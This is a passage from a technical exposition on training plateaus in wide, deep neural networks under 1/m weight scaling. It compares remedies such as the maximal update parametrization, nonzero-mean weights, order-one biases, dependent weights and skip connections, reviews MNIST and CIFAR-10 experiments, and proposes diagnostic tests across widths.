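These plateaus come from excessive depth at ordinary weight scales. The integrable network also starts flat because many small factors are multiplied together, so the argument about the chain should carry over. But neither Orvieto and colleagues nor Everett and colleagues trained networks with intermediate weights of size 1/m, and Hajjar and colleagues used only stochastic gradient descent. Adam's quick escape from this start is therefore a prediction. A quick check before a long run is to compute the gradients on the first batch and compare their typical size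 in each layer with ε.

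## Changing the initial weights or the architecture instead

A large first learning rate makes up for signals that are already tiny, and Adam probably does too. Drawing the weights and biases differently, or adding connections that bypass the small matrices, can instead make the signals start at a normal size. All of these fixes make the output start to change during training, but in several cases most of the network then contributes almost nothing.

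### Larger intermediate weights

The maximal update parametrization gives the intermediate weights a size of 1/√m and shrinks only the output weights to 1/m. Neither the forward nor the backward signal then shrinks from layer to layer, so the overlaps Aˡ and the scaled backward signals m gˡ have order one in every hidden layer. The effective learning rates are the same as in the integrable network, so the earlier formulas for the direct effects of a step still apply. None of their factors now shrinks with width, so every layer moves on the first step at any depth.

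The combined effect on the output is also simple. Let Gˡ be the average, over the units of layer l, of the scaled backward signal for the training example ξ times the one for another input ζ. For a small learning rate, the output on ζ changes by

−ηℓ′ × [(ξ · ζ)G¹ + A¹G² + … + Aᴸ⁻¹Gᴸ + Aᴸ]

with one term for each set of weights. If ζ is the training example itself, no term is negative, so the output moves in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a ReLU network with six hidden layers, the usual factor of √2 in the hidden weights, and an input of length one. Every A is then 1, every G is 1/2, and the bracket equals 4. In the integrable network of width 1,024 with the same constants, the bracket is about 2 × 10⁻¹², because the term for each intermediate matrix contains a factor of 1/m from each of the other four.

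The small output weights allow these learning rates. If the output weights had size 1/√m, the backward signal would be √m times larger, and the same rates would make the hidden layers blow up as the width grows. Lowering the rates to prevent this leads to the NTK parametrization, where the features barely change.

Switching an integrable network to this rule takes one line of code. If the code keeps a factor of 1/m in front of the trainable parameters w and uses the learning rate ηm², it is enough to multiply the initial w of the intermediate layers by √m. Replacing the factor 1/m with 1/√m also works, but it is easy to forget that the learning rate must then fall from ηm² to ηm. Otherwise the updates are m times too large.

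#### What the network learns

The initial random matrices affect the pre-activations throughout training. When a layer's activations change, the next layer's initial matrix turns that change into a new Gaussian term in each unit's pre-activation, with variance equal to the mean square of the change. The learned updates also contribute. In the integrable network, the Gaussian terms have an extra factor of 1/√m and vanish in the infinite-width limit.

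These terms help keep the features of different examples distinct. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that under the maximal update parametrization, the features in each layer move far from their starting values but stay linearly independent, meaning that no training example's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others'.

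Because the last layer's activation vectors are linearly independent, full-batch training with a convex loss can converge only to a global minimum. Each step changes the output weights in proportion to the sum, over the examples, of ℓ′ times these activations. At convergence that sum is zero, so linear independence requires ℓ′ to be zero for every example, and a convex loss is then at its minimum on each one. The theorem does not guarantee that training converges, and it gives no estimate of how long convergence would take.

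The proof needs an activation function with two continuous, bounded derivatives, whose shifted and rescaled copies, at different scales, cannot add up to a constant. Tanh, the sigmoid and SiLU qualify, but ReLU does not. The second requirement matters in the first layer because moving a unit's input weights along a line changes its pre-activations on different examples at different rates. If the activations were linearly dependent, a sum of rescaled copies of the activation function would always equal zero, which the requirement rules out. The proof also requires that no two inputs are orthogonal and that no input has inner products of equal magnitude with two others. Inputs drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one.

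Chen and colleagues also measured how much the first-layer features changed, and how diverse they were, in three-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 at increasing widths. They measured diversity by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the features of different images, which is close to zero when the features are nearly linearly dependent. Under the integrable rule, the features changed, but their diversity fell as the networks got wider. Under the NTK and standard parametrizations, the features stayed diverse but close to their starting values. Only the maximal update networks had features that both changed and stayed diverse.

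The drawback of this remedy is mostly theoretical. The network is no longer an average over a distribution of units in every layer, so it loses the simple integral description that motivated the 1/m rule. This matters little in practice, since training has no plateau that grows with width and needs no special first step.

### Weights with a nonzero mean

Dividing by m is the right scaling for a sum whose terms share a nonzero mean, so another way to get the integrable network to start learning is to give its weights a nonzero mean. Hajjar and colleagues analyse this version. They keep the factor of 1/m and the naive learning rates, but in every layer l after the first they draw the trainable numbers from a bell curve centred on uˡ instead of zero.

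A pre-activation in layer 2 then has two parts. The random part is of order 1/√m, as before. The other part is u² times the average activation of layer 1, which by the law of large numbers converges to a fixed number. Since this part is the same for every unit, all the units of layer 2 have the same pre-activation in the limit. Layer 3 averages identical activations, so its units are identical too, and so on up to the last hidden layer. Writing Cˡ for the common value in layer l, with superscripts again marking layers,

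C² = u² × (average of σ(z) over a Gaussian z with variance ‖ξ‖²)

Cˡ = uˡ σ(Cˡ⁻¹), for l = 3, …, L

f(ξ) ≈ uᴸ⁺¹ σ(Cᴸ)

For ReLU with every mean equal to 1, each Cˡ and the output are about 0.4 times the length of the input. The untrained network therefore gives the same output for any two inputs of equal length. Hajjar and colleagues recommend a mean of 1 for ReLU because the means multiply from layer to layer, so any other constant would make the signal grow or shrink with depth.

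For tanh, positive and negative values cancel, so C² is zero and a nonzero mean does not restore the forward signal. The nonzero mean does restore the backward signal, because the backward recursion averages the derivatives of the layer above, which include the nonzero mean of the output weights. The update to W² then has its full effect, and tanh networks also move away from their initialization.

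#### The collapse

The restored backward signal has the same defect as the forward one. It varies between units in the last hidden layer, because each has its own output weight, but every unit below that receives the same average. All units in layers 2 to L−1 therefore have the same backward signal.

In matrices 3 to L−1, the backward signal and the activation in a weight's update are the same for every unit, so every weight in the matrix shifts by the same amount. W² is an exception because the first layer's activations differ between units, and Wᴸ is an exception because the last layer's backward signals do. Hajjar and colleagues show that this pattern holds at every later step.

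The trained network therefore behaves like a much smaller one. The wide first layer computes a single number from the input, a chain of one-unit layers transforms that number, and the wide last layer turns it into the output. ReLU limits the network further. Let c(ξ) be the common activation in layer L−1, which is never negative. Each unit in layer L receives c(ξ) times its own constant. Because multiplying ReLU's input by a nonnegative number multiplies its output by the same number, the network's output is c(ξ) times a constant that does not depend on the input. A network with one output therefore cannot be positive for some inputs and negative for others. By the same argument, a ten-class classifier would rank the classes in the same order for every input.

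Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura noticed this collapse in 2019, and Nguyen and Pham later proved it for independent weights. The weights shift equally only if each weight's update does not depend on its own value. Weight decay breaks that condition because it pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. It should not help much, though, because the units in a layer all compute the same function even without that condition.

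At finite width m, the units still differ by about 1/√m, and training might amplify these differences, much as it amplifies small weights near a saddle. This may partly explain why Nguyen's networks with four weight layers learned to classify digits from nonzero-mean weights. These networks are also the mildest case, since only one hidden layer collapses. The loss fell very slowly in the deeper networks that Hajjar and colleagues trained.

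### Biases of order one

The collapse of the units depends on equal initial biases. Nguyen and Pham show that if the biases differ, a unit in layers 2 to L−1 computes a function that depends on its own initial bias, so the units in a layer need not be copies of one another. This suggests leaving the initial biases at order one while still scaling the weights by 1/m and giving them mean zero.

Hajjar and colleagues find that each pre-activation after the first layer is a weighted sum of order 1/√m plus a bias drawn from a standard normal distribution, so it equals the bias in the infinite-width limit. The activations do not vanish in any layer, but after the first layer they are the same for every input, and the untrained network's output is the output bias, a single random number.

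The backward signal does not benefit, because backpropagation multiplies derivatives by weights and never adds a bias. It still loses a factor of √m at each matrix. If every layer is to move on the first step, the weights in hidden layer l need a learning rate

m^((L−l)/2) times the naive one, for l = 1, …, L

and the output weights need only the naive rate. With six hidden layers of 1,024 units, the factors from the first hidden layer to the sixth are about 3 × 10⁷, 10⁶, 3 × 10⁴, 10³, 32 and 1. By contrast, the large first step for the ordinary integrable network multiplies the rate of every intermediate layer by 10⁶. The rates are lower here because the forward signal no longer needs correcting.

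The biases need separate learning rates because their gradients lack the weights' factor of 1/m. In the first step, the hidden biases of layer l ≥ 2 use a rate of ηm^((L−l+2)/2). After that, the weights return to the naive rates and the hidden biases use ηm. The output bias uses η throughout.

These learning rates do not require a homogeneous activation. With tanh, this approach has a further advantage over the ordinary large first step, because the activations before and after the update contain the same biases. They therefore overlap strongly, and the update to each matrix takes effect.

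With the naive rates alone, such a network would not be stuck either. The last hidden layer would move on the first step, and the backward signal would then reach one layer further down with each step, as it does in a sigmoid network.

The drawback is that the network carries little information about its input. On the first step, the updates to W³ and the weights above it multiply activations that consist only of biases, so the direction of these updates does not depend on the training example. Later updates do contain the input, but Hajjar and colleagues estimate that an update typically changes a pre-activation by 0.01 or less, against a bias of about 1. The difference between two inputs therefore shrinks at every layer. This shrinkage does not depend on the width, which is some progress, but the network would need many steps to undo it.

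### Weights that depend on one another

Mean-zero weights of size 1/m can still carry a signal if they depend on one another. Suppose each unit q in the first hidden layer has d input weights, forming a vector w_q of standard normal numbers, and each unit j in layer 2 has a random vector v_j of the same length. Let the weight joining them be

W² entry for (j, q) = (v_j · w_q) / m

Taken one at a time, these weights have mean zero and size 1/m, and no two of them are correlated. But the activation of unit q also depends on w_q, so the products in the weighted sum no longer cancel. As the width grows, the pre-activation of unit j tends to

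h²ⱼ(ξ) = κ (v_j · ξ)

where κ is the average slope of σ over the units of the first layer, 1/2 for ReLU. The signal has order one, it depends on the input, and it differs from unit to unit.

The backward signal can also vanish. A first-layer unit receives w_q · V, where V is the average over layer 2 of v_j times the backward signal at unit j. If unit j's outgoing weights are unrelated to v_j, V is zero and the first-layer unit receives no signal. Each unit's incoming and outgoing weights must therefore both be related to its label.

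In *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks*, Pham and Nguyen generalize this idea to a condition they call bidirectional diversity. As in the early mean-field constructions, each weight is a function of the random labels of the two units it joins. For any pattern of weights over the units of the layer below and any pattern over the layer above, an infinitely wide layer must contain units whose incoming and outgoing weights are arbitrarily close to that pair of patterns. The example above restores the signals but doesn't satisfy the full condition, because its patterns are only linear functions of the labels.

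Independent weights cannot satisfy this condition in networks with three or more weight layers. If a unit's weights are independent with mean zero, the average of their product with any fixed pattern over the layer below tends to zero as that layer widens. This holds for every unit, so the weights of all units look alike as functions on the layer below.

#### What training preserves

The condition only concerns the initial weights, but Pham and Nguyen show that it holds at every finite training time. In an infinitely wide network, a single unit has no influence on the signals the rest of the network produces. The path of its incoming and outgoing weights therefore depends only on where they started and on those signals, and one can trace it backwards. For any pair of weight patterns at time T, some starting pair would have led there. Some units started close to that pair, and by continuity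 they end up close to the chosen one. A layer that begins with units of every kind therefore still has them at time T.

With this variety in the weights, the units in each hidden layer, including the last, can together approximate any function of the input. When the output weights stop changing, the errors are uncorrelated with all of these functions, so no systematic error remains. For a convex loss, the network has then reached the lowest loss any function of the input could achieve. The same argument applies before the first step, so the network cannot start at a stationary point unless it is already optimal.

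The theorem assumes that training converges in a specific sense, which includes the output weights' rate of change going to zero uniformly over the units. It also assumes bounded activations, such as tanh or the sigmoid, and a loss with a bounded derivative, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The width goes to infinity before the training time does, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

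Such initial weights are harder to produce in practice because ordinary random number generators produce independent weights. One has to design a function of two labels for each layer and sample from it, with a width large enough for the sampled units to cover the patterns the task needs. Nguyen and Pham describe initial weights of this sort as under-explored.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the signal has a route that avoids the weight matrix. Suppose every hidden layer after the first has one:

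xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + σ(Wˡxˡ⁻¹), for l = 2, …, L

If the weights have size 1/m and mean zero, and σ(0) = 0, the second term is only of order 1/√m. Every layer's activations are therefore approximately x¹, which has order one. Backpropagation also follows the skip connections, so the derivative of the output with respect to any layer's activations is approximately the vector of output weights, which have size 1/m. Neither the activations nor these derivatives shrink from layer to layer, so the naive learning rates give an order-one update in every layer on the first step.

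The chain of single numbers abcd is stuck when b and c are both zero. Skip connections around b and c change the product to a(1 + b)(1 + c)d, whose derivative with respect to b is ad at b = c = 0.

So a residual network of this kind starts with blocks that do nothing, but it does not start at a stationary point. The untrained network behaves like a network with one hidden layer and begins to use its depth as the blocks grow. With a smooth activation, all the blocks initially receive nearly the same activations and backward signal, so their first updates are nearly identical. The updates then diverge because each block also receives what the blocks below it have added. This remedy fails for an activation with zero slope at zero, such as squared ReLU, because the slope multiplies the backward signal inside every block.

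#### The size of the weights inside a block

Many residual blocks contain two matrices with an activation between them, so a block adds Vσ(Ux) to its input x. If both matrices are m by m, with independent mean-zero weights of size 1/m, the skip connection does not help the block itself learn. Neither U nor V can start learning until the other has moved, as with W² and W³ in a plain network with four weight layers. The first layer and the output weights still learn, and the loss falls, but in the infinite-width limit the blocks never contribute.

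The law for escape times suggests how long this lasts at finite width. A gradient only has to pass through the other matrices in its own block, so the delay depends on the number of small matrices per block rather than in the whole network. By this heuristic, blocks with one small matrix have no delay, blocks with two have a delay of order log m, and blocks with k ≥ 3 have a delay of order m^((k−2)/2). A network of a hundred two-matrix blocks would start about as easily as a plain network with four weight layers.

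Theories of wide residual networks avoid this problem in different ways. Nguyen and Pham mention one that builds the network from many two-layer blocks, each with the 1/m scaling. If the signal between blocks has a fixed number of dimensions, each neuron sums over only that many inputs, so the inner weights can be of order one and the factor of 1/m appears only once, at the block's output. With mean-zero weights, each block initially adds only about 1/√m to the signal, so in the wide limit the signal starts out passing through the blocks unchanged. Both layers of each block still learn from the first step, as in a network with one hidden layer.

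The alternative is to use weights of size 1/√m inside the blocks, so that each block adds a random contribution of order one from the start. A factor of 1/√B in front of each of the B blocks keeps these contributions from making the signal grow with depth. The size of the signals then does not depend on the width, so the network does not start at a stationary point.

A single long skip connection does less. Fang and colleagues, whose work Nguyen and Pham discuss, proved a global convergence result for a network in which a connection carries the first layer's signal directly to the last hidden layer. The variety of the first layer's units therefore reaches the top of the network without dependent weights to carry it through the layers between. But if the matrices on the bypassed route are independent, mean-zero and of size 1/m, the size count implies that they don't move. With at least three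 hidden layers, the route contains at least two of these matrices in a row, and none can move until the others do. The network can still fit its data, but it does so as a shallower network.

### The remedies side by side

The table describes the start of training in a wide network with at least four weight layers. In every row except the first, the weights after the first layer keep the size 1/m.

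| Remedy | Signal restored | Dependence on the input at the start | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate weights of size 1/√m (μP) | Forward and backward | Full | No simple integral description of the limit |
| Weights with a nonzero mean | Forward and backward, but only backward for tanh | Only through the input's length | Units in layers 2 to L−1 become copies of one another |
| Biases of order one | Forward | None after the first layer | Large first-step rates that differ by layer, then weak dependence on the input |
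| Dependent weights with bidirectional diversity | Forward and backward | Full | Specially designed sampling, with guarantees only for bounded activations |
| Skip connections, one small matrix per block | Forward and backward | Full | A changed architecture, with blocks that start out redundant |
| Skip connections, two small matrices per block | Forward and backward between blocks, neither within them | Full | Blocks stay idle for a time of order log m |

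## Testing the prediction on real networks

Hajjar and colleagues trained networks with seven weight layers at the naive learning rates, and the output never changed. Chen and colleagues trained networks with four weight layers, which the same theorem covers, but those networks learned. The difference in depth and training time probably explains the different results. Anyone can check a given network by training it at several widths.

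### Six hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Hajjar and colleagues used two image datasets with ten classes each. MNIST has 60,000 training images of digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of animals and vehicles, which they converted to greyscale. Each dataset also has 10,000 test images. Every network had six hidden layers of 1,024 units. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent on batches of 512 images, using the cross-entropy loss and a base learning rate of 0.01. Training lasted 600 steps on MNIST and 1,200 on CIFAR-10, or about 5 and 12 passes through the data.

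The table gives the share of test images that the networks classified correctly, averaged over five random starts.

| Method | Dataset | ReLU | GELU | ELU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rates | MNIST | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Large first step | MNIST | 0.113 | 0.956 | 0.964 | 0.932 |
| Maximal update (μP) | MNIST | 0.954 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.905 |
| Large first step | CIFAR-10 | 0.100 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.284 |
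| Maximal update (μP) | CIFAR-10 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.356 | 0.304 |

With the naive rates, the loss stayed at its starting value and the output stayed at zero for all 600 steps. The accuracy of 0.098 probably means that the network classified every test image as "0". *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017) lists 980 zeros in the MNIST test set, so a network that always predicts "0" scores exactly 0.098. This would happen if the ten outputs were so small that the software rounded them to ten equal probabilities, since a tie usually goes to the first class.

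The run was too short to show whether the network would eventually learn. At a base rate of 0.01, 600 steps amount to 6 units of training time, while the chain formula gives a delay of about 10,900 units for this depth and width, or roughly a million steps. The result confirms that such a network can look completely stuck in an ordinary training run, but because Hajjar and colleagues used a single width, it provides no evidence on how the delay grows with width.

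The large first step worked for three of the four activations. It beat the maximal update parametrization with ELU on both datasets and with tanh on MNIST, and did worse in the other cases. These differences are hard to interpret because the published averages omit the spread between random starts and all methods shared one base learning rate. The large-first-step networks also had a calibrated first update, which may have given them an early advantage in such short runs.

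The two variants that change the initial weights or biases did much worse, even with the best activation for each. Weights with a nonzero mean reached 0.209 on MNIST and 0.154 on CIFAR-10, both with ELU. Biases of order one reached 0.113 and 0.100, both with GELU. In both variants the output moved away from its starting value, but the training loss fell very slowly.

The bias variant's scores match those of a network that ignores the image and always gives the same answer. On MNIST, the best constant answer is "1", the most common digit in the training set (6,742 examples), which is correct for 11.35% of the test images. The CIFAR-10 classes are equally common, so any constant answer is correct for 10%. This fits the earlier analysis, in which random biases drown out the input.

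The nonzero-mean network passes only one number per image through its middle layers. With ReLU, it would also rank the ten classes in the same order for every image. ELU does not have this second restriction, because scaling its input does not always scale its output by the same factor. The network can therefore rank the classes differently for different values of that number, which may explain why ELU did best but still scored only 0.209.

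### Why ReLU fails after the large first step

ReLU networks with the large first step also scored 0.113 and 0.100. The 0.113, on MNIST, is again the score for always answering "1", although Hajjar and colleagues describe it as better than chance. A network that learned only how common each digit is would barely lower its cross-entropy, from 2.3026, the value for ten equal probabilities, to about 2.3012.

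To look for the cause, Hajjar and colleagues measured how varied the signals were after the first step. They passed the first 5,000 MNIST training images through each network and computed the rank of the resulting vectors in every layer. The rank is the number of independent directions the vectors span. They ignored any direction whose strength (singular value) was below about one ten-thousandth of the strongest.

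Under the maximal update parametrization, the rank stayed at about 100 or more in every layer for all four activations. After the large first step, the rank in ReLU networks was about ten times lower than in the others beyond the fourth layer, and it fell to 1 in the last layers.

A rank of 1 in the last hidden layer is enough to explain why the network gives every image the same answer. The ten outputs then stay in the same order from image to image, as they do in a ReLU network with nonzero-mean weights.

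The rank is most likely low because the full-rank initial matrices contribute almost nothing after the large first step. ReLU networks reached 0.954 on MNIST under the maximal update parametrization, which keeps these matrices. The two methods are otherwise almost equivalent, so this comparison is nearly a controlled experiment, although the calibrated first step also differed.

The reason ReLU does worse than the other activations is less clear. One possibility is that it makes the signals of different images more alike with each layer. Tanh, GELU and ELU act as linear functions after the first hidden layer of the untrained network, and wide random linear layers preserve the angles between signals. ReLU remains nonlinear at any scale. For two inputs at right angles, the standard formula for wide random ReLU layers gives a cosine of 0.32 between their activations in layer 1, 0.49 in layer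 2 and 0.78 in layer 6.

The first update to a weight matrix is a sum of 512 terms, one per image, and each term responds to inputs that resemble that image's activations. If all 512 activation vectors point in similar directions, the updated matrix responds mostly to one pattern. The next layer then receives less varied signals, and this loss compounds with depth. One could test this with leaky ReLU. As its slope for negative inputs rises towards 1, the function becomes linear and the rank should recover.

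Hajjar and colleagues do not establish whether the linear behaviour of the other activations or some other property explains the difference. They also measured the rank after only the first of 600 training steps. Directions below the cutoff were weak but still present, so later updates could have strengthened them. The accuracy suggests that this did not happen within the 600 steps, but a longer run might give a different result.

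### Networks with four weight layers that do learn

Chen and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers, the smallest depth at which the theorem predicts no learning. They used the integrable rule with the naive rates and the activation SiLU, which is smooth and zero at zero, so the theorem's conditions on depth and activation hold. The widths doubled from 8 to 4,096. They trained each network to separate ten CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, with targets of +1 and −1. Training ran for 1,000 steps at a base learning rate of 0.1, with all ten images used at every step, and they repeated each width with ten random initializations.

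The training loss fell below 0.05 at all widths. The first-layer features also changed substantially, which is a clear sign that the networks left their starting point, because the backward signal reaches the first layer only through both small intermediate matrices. The features were less diverse in wider networks.

The theorem applies to a fixed number of steps as the width grows, so it does not rule out learning at width 4,096. A plausible but conjectural explanation is that the delay at four weight layers is mild and training continued long enough to get past it.

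The chain formula gives a delay of about 3.5 time units for four weight layers at width 4,096, if the target correlates strongly with the first-layer activations (Γ = 1). SiLU has a slope of 1/2 at zero, which lengthens the delay about fourfold, to 14 units. At a base learning rate of 0.1, that is 140 steps, or 700 steps if Γ = 0.2. Both are within the 1,000 steps that Chen and colleagues ran. The delay would exceed the run only if Γ were below about 0.14.

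The small dataset makes escaping easier. Even if the labels were unrelated to the images, with ten examples they would correlate with the features by chance, at about 1/√10, or 0.3, of the size of the part of the features that varies between images. With 5,000 examples, the chance correlation would be only 0.014 of that size. The result therefore does not show that a network of this kind would learn a realistic task equally fast.

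If the conjecture is right, the same network would look stuck at a large enough width, about 90,000 for Γ = 0.2 and 1,000 steps. Doubling the number of steps would raise that width to about two billion, because the delay grows logarithmically with width. By contrast, Hajjar and colleagues trained their seven-layer networks for less than a thousandth of the networks' estimated delay.

Plots of the loss over time at each width would test the prediction. With Γ = 0.2, each quadrupling of the width should delay the drop in the loss by about 140 steps. If the drop came at the same time at all large widths, something else would have to explain why the networks learned.

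The delay doesn't explain why diversity fell. In the integrable network, the first layer's weights start at ordinary size, and their random values should help keep ten images distinct. The updates may have cancelled part of that variety, but the escape calculation gives no reason to expect this.

### A test across widths

The following test shows whether small initial weights are the reason a real network fails to learn.

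1. Build the network at four or more widths, such as 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192. Keep the depth, data and base learning rate the same, and let the code scale the weights and learning rates as it normally does. Use single precision and about five random starts per width.
2. Before training, pass the same batch through every network. Record the root mean square of each hidden layer's activations and of the derivatives of the output with respect to its pre-activations.
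3. Plot these sizes against width, with both axes logarithmic, and measure the slopes. Under the integrable rule, the activation slope is 0 in the first hidden layer and falls by 1/2 with each further layer. The backward slope is −1 in the last hidden layer and falls by 1/2 with each layer towards the input. Under the maximal update parametrization, the slopes are 0 and −1 in every layer.
4. Train for about ten steps and measure again.
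5. Continue until the loss has fallen by a fixed fraction, such as 10%, and plot the number of steps this took against width.
6. Multiply the initial intermediate weights by √m, leave the learning rates for the stored matrices unchanged, and repeat step 5. A plateau caused by the 1/m rule should no longer lengthen with width.

For step 3, it can be easier to multiply each measured size by the power of the width that should cancel its trend and check that the result is flat. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) does this for a type of network that carries a recurrent state. The theory predicted that certain internal vectors would shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width. After multiplication by that square root, their measured sizes at widths 256, 512 and 1,024 were roughly constant under the proposed scaling, but not under the standard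 one. Width 768 is missing from the comparison because training was unstable there.

Measuring activations over the first few training steps helps locate a fault. In their guide to the maximal update parametrization, the research group EleutherAI and the chip company Cerebras train small two-layer language models at several widths for ten steps, correcting a standard network one part at a time. With the original weights and learning rates, activations grow with width at every step. Correcting only the initial weights keeps activations steady at first, but they grow after each update. When the hidden learning rates are also corrected, only the output still grows. Trends present before training therefore come from the initial weights, and trends that appear later usually come from the learning rates.

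A layer's output changes both because its weights change and because its input activations change, so the total change can hide how each effect scales with width. Haas and colleagues compute the two separately, the first as the change in the weight matrix times the current activations and the second as the initial matrix times the change in the activations. Under the maximal update parametrization, neither should shrink as width grows. In an integrable network, both shrink while the network is stuck. After it escapes, the first is of order one, but the second still shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the width.

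Haas and colleagues also tested whether predictions for infinite width hold in practice. In Transformers trained for about 2,000 batches, the alignment between weight updates and activations depended only weakly on width. This supports using slopes measured at ordinary widths, although estimates from a few narrow networks can still be noisy.

Step 5 shows whether a network has a plateau that grows with width or simply learns slowly. On a log-log plot of escape time against width, the slope should be about 1/2, 1 and 3/2 for five, six and seven weight layers, respectively. With four weight layers, the escape time grows like log m, so the points should lie on a straight line when only the width axis is logarithmic. The full test may take too much compute for a deep network, since seven weight layers could need about a million steps at width 1,024 and a base rate of 0.01. In that case, one can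 remove hidden layers until five weight layers remain and check that quadrupling the width doubles the escape time.

Networks without the 1/m problem behave differently as width grows. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image and language models under the maximal update parametrization, without repeating data in most runs. Early in training, the loss curves of sufficiently wide networks were nearly identical. A width of 128 was enough on a set of 5 million small images, about 512 on the larger ImageNet photographs, and about 4,000 on Wikipedia text. On the harder tasks, narrower networks later fell behind wider ones, whereas with the 1/m problem the wider networks fall behind first.

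### Other reasons for a flat loss

A flat loss at the start of training has many possible causes, and most do not depend on width the way the 1/m rule does.

| Cause | What the measurements show | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of size 1/m | Signals shrink with depth, and faster at larger widths | Enlarge the intermediate weights by √m |
| Wrong constant in the initial weights | Signals shrink with depth at the same rate at every width | Change the constant |
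| Learning rate too low | Signals have normal size, and the loss falls slowly from the first step | Raise the rate tenfold |
| Saturated tanh or sigmoid units | Activations sit near their limits, and backward signals are tiny | Reduce the weights or the learning rate |
| Dead ReLU units | Many units output exactly zero for every input | Count these units, then try leaky ReLU |
| Weights missing from the optimizer | Gradients are normal, but some weights never change | Compare the weights before and after a step |
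| Rank collapse | Every input gets nearly the same prediction, up to a multiplier | Measure the rank in each layer |
| Target uncorrelated with the first-layer features | Signals have normal size, but the plateau remains with larger weights | Try an easier target |

Dead units and saturation often follow an update that was too large, so the loss may jump before it goes flat, which does not happen with the 1/m rule. A very low learning rate can also make the loss look flat, but the network's output then changes steadily, whereas near a saddle it hardly changes for a long time and then changes quickly.

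Plateaus can also appear after training has made some progress. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier work that traced some of these plateaus to redundant hidden units, and evidence that their length can depend strongly on the covariance of the data. In these cases the signals need not be small, and scaling up the initial weights would not obviously help.

Low numerical precision can prevent a network that would otherwise start learning slowly from ever starting. In the example of six hidden layers with 1,024 units, the last layer's activations are typically half the smallest positive value that half precision, a 16-bit format, can store. With tanh, about two thirds of them round to zero, and so does the output. Activations are about 10⁻⁶ at width 256, which is large enough to store, but at width 4,096 they are about 10⁻⁹ and all round to zero.

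On a logarithmic plot, the activations therefore follow the predicted slope up to some width and then become zero. The weight updates that depend on these activations are then zero too, and a larger first learning rate cannot restore them because it multiplies zero. Loss scaling, which multiplies the loss to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, enlarges only the backward signals. Running the first steps in single precision avoids the problem, as does using bfloat16, another 16-bit format that covers nearly the same range of magnitudes as single precision but stores fewer digits.
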